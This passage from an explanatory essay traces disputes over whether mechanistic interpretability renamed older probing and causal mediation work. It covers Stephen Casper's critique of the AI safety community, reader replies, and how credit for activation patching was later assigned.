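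If the guess is right, Artzi had a point about precedent. Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan published "Language encodes geographical information" in 2009. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) had already compared transformers with Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, and found that the transformers didn't encode much more geography. The question is still open, and *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) applied Gurnee and Tegmark's kind of probing to Word2Vec and a similar method, GloVe. This dispute is about what a successful probe proves, and none of these studies needs an intervention.

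Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again", without naming a paper. Probing was indeed an older method. The newsletter article *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?* calls it "standard methodology" and notes that researchers had used it extensively on BERT. But probing finds correlations, so reinventing it is different from giving causal analysis a new name.

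Michael Saxon blamed people who study language models without engaging with the computational linguistics literature, again without naming a target. Saxon also put part of the blame on the other side, for policies that made it harder for early-career researchers to post and publicise their papers before review. Only one of the quoted posts, by Tim Davidson in 2024, names mechanistic interpretability. Davidson describes the community as rediscovering "manifolds with non-trivial topologies", which are curved shapes, such as rings, that can appear in a network's activations.

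These posts are good evidence that computational linguists saw a pattern of missing citations. They only partly support a charge of rebranding, because they concern probes, word vectors and geometry, and one was aimed at a rival approach. The posts also don't show how common the problem was, because Saphra and Wiegreffe chose them to illustrate a conflict.

### Stephen Casper's criticism from inside

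Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, made a longer list from within the AI safety community. *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, part of Casper's series of forum posts, argues that this community had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed several paradigms". Casper had often heard people there advise junior researchers not to spend much time reading the literature. A survey Casper co-wrote had 21 subsections on methods for studying networks' insides, and only one was about circuits.

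In the most detailed example, Olah's team studied polysemantic neurons and superposition while another group studied the same problems under the name "entanglement." Casper traces the entanglement research to a 2012 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, and notes that Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had used both "polysemous" and "superposition" for word vectors in 2016. Casper says the essay *Zoom In* mentioned the entanglement research but cited none of it.

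Casper also argues that explaining a network as a program is much like program synthesis, in which software writes a program to fit a specification or a set of examples. Program synthesis is an established and very difficult field, and Casper thinks the safety community neglected it. Casper likewise regards contrast-consistent search, a method for detecting dishonesty, as a form of probing.

Activation patching isn't on the list. The closest comparison came from a reader, who suggested that causal scrubbing was very similar to work by Geiger, Thomas Icard and Potts. Causal scrubbing, which safety researchers introduced in 2022, tests a proposed explanation by swapping activations that the explanation treats as interchangeable and checking whether the model still behaves the same way. This plainly resembles interchange interventions. But the reader admitted not having looked closely, and Casper,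 who called causal scrubbing "exciting", hadn't said that it repeated Geiger's work.

Casper's larger concern was whether the research was useful. In an interview with Filan, Casper said that most interpretability research in AI safety aimed at basic understanding, and that more of it should aim at finding and fixing faults in models. Neglecting earlier work matters more on this view, because it wastes time that the safety community may not have.

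### The replies

Saphra and Wiegreffe don't include any replies from the people criticised in the social media posts. Casper's post drew a more direct response because many of its readers belonged to the community it described.

One reader agreed that researchers might learn from program synthesis, but found it "far too strong" to call mechanistic interpretability a reinvention of it. The reader also defended small examples, arguing that solving toy problems has often led scientists to theories that work on real ones. The reply about reinvention is reasonable, because two fields can face a similar problem without one copying the other, and neither field had a method that could turn a large network into a readable program.

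Another reader argued that reinventing and reframing ideas is valuable in itself. Casper, posting as scasper, accepted that reframing can be productive but denied that it had been in these cases, and wrote that the work on superposition had created "generational confusion and insularity". The two sides disagree about whether reframing is worthwhile when newcomers can no longer find the older papers.

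Casper also thanked Olah and Nanda for discussions and comments, and acknowledged that a 2022 Anthropic paper discussed related work much more thoroughly than the earlier articles did. So at least some of the people criticised had begun to correct the omission.

### What mediation analysis didn't provide

Much of the early work under the new name did not draw on mediation analysis. Researchers explained curve detectors, and how small language models complete phrases, by reading the models' weights. Patching can show that a neuron matters for a prediction, but not what pattern of weights makes that neuron respond to a curve.

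Vig and colleagues gave a small part of such an explanation. They examined the three attention heads with the largest effects on a sentence about a nurse and a farmer. When the model processed "she", one head attended to the nurse, another to the words just after the nurse, and the third to the farmer. This suggests what each head contributes, but not how the model combines these contributions to choose a continuation.

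They also tested whether heads interact by comparing the effect of changing all of them at once with the sum of their separate effects. The two differed by at most 11.3 percent, so they concluded that the heads worked mostly independently. The research on induction heads, by contrast, explained how pairs of heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge this as an advance.

Davies and Khakzar (2024) describe mechanistic interpretability as a distinct research area that studies the features and "implicit algorithms" models learn, while acknowledging that efforts to understand networks internally go back to the early days of deep learning. This is a fair description of the field's ambition, but it doesn't neatly separate the field from the work of Geiger and colleagues, who were also looking for an algorithm.

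The dates also count against the idea that someone chose the phrase to rename causal analysis. Olah remembers using it to set his work apart from saliency maps, when research on circuits was still about images. *Zoom In* appeared in March 2020, a month before the first two papers on patching. But the computational linguists had independently reached a similar view of saliency methods. Vig and colleagues objected that such methods typically ignore a model's internal structure, and proposed mediation analysis to connect that structure with the model's behaviour.

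### Method, name and credit

The complaint is right about the method. Vig and colleagues had described the operation, given a formula for its effect and reported results on GPT-2 in 2020, and Geiger and colleagues had used it to test for an algorithm. The researchers who later called it activation patching didn't invent it, but they refined it, reduced the compute it needed and applied it to new questions. The complaint doesn't apply to everything called mechanistic interpretability, because reading a circuit from weights is a different method with a different history.

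The name "mechanistic interpretability" began as a label for research on image classifiers. It spread to causal analysis of language models only after Olah's team and others had moved to language. By then it covered both new work and old techniques, so "a new name for older causal analysis" describes only part of the field. Some researchers who did the older analysis have since adopted the vocabulary. For example, dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists 2025 papers by Belinkov with "Mechanistic Analysis" and "Automatic Circuit Discovery" in their titles. That November, FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, posted Belinkov's talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* (2025). Its summary refers to 40 years of interpretability research, which is much longer than the phrase has existed.

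Later work has been inconsistent in crediting the earlier research. The main research papers on patching, by Meng and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, both acknowledge the 2020 gender study. But Nanda's guide, which beginners were more likely to read, credited the technique to the 2022 paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe correct this in a footnote that names Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues as the first to apply the technique to neural networks. Nobody seems to have counted how many later papers on patching cite either study, so it isn't clear whether the guide's mistake was typical. The field has still included earlier researchers such as Geiger, Bau and Casper, who co-wrote the 2025 agenda by Sharkey and colleagues, as did Nanda and researchers from Anthropic.
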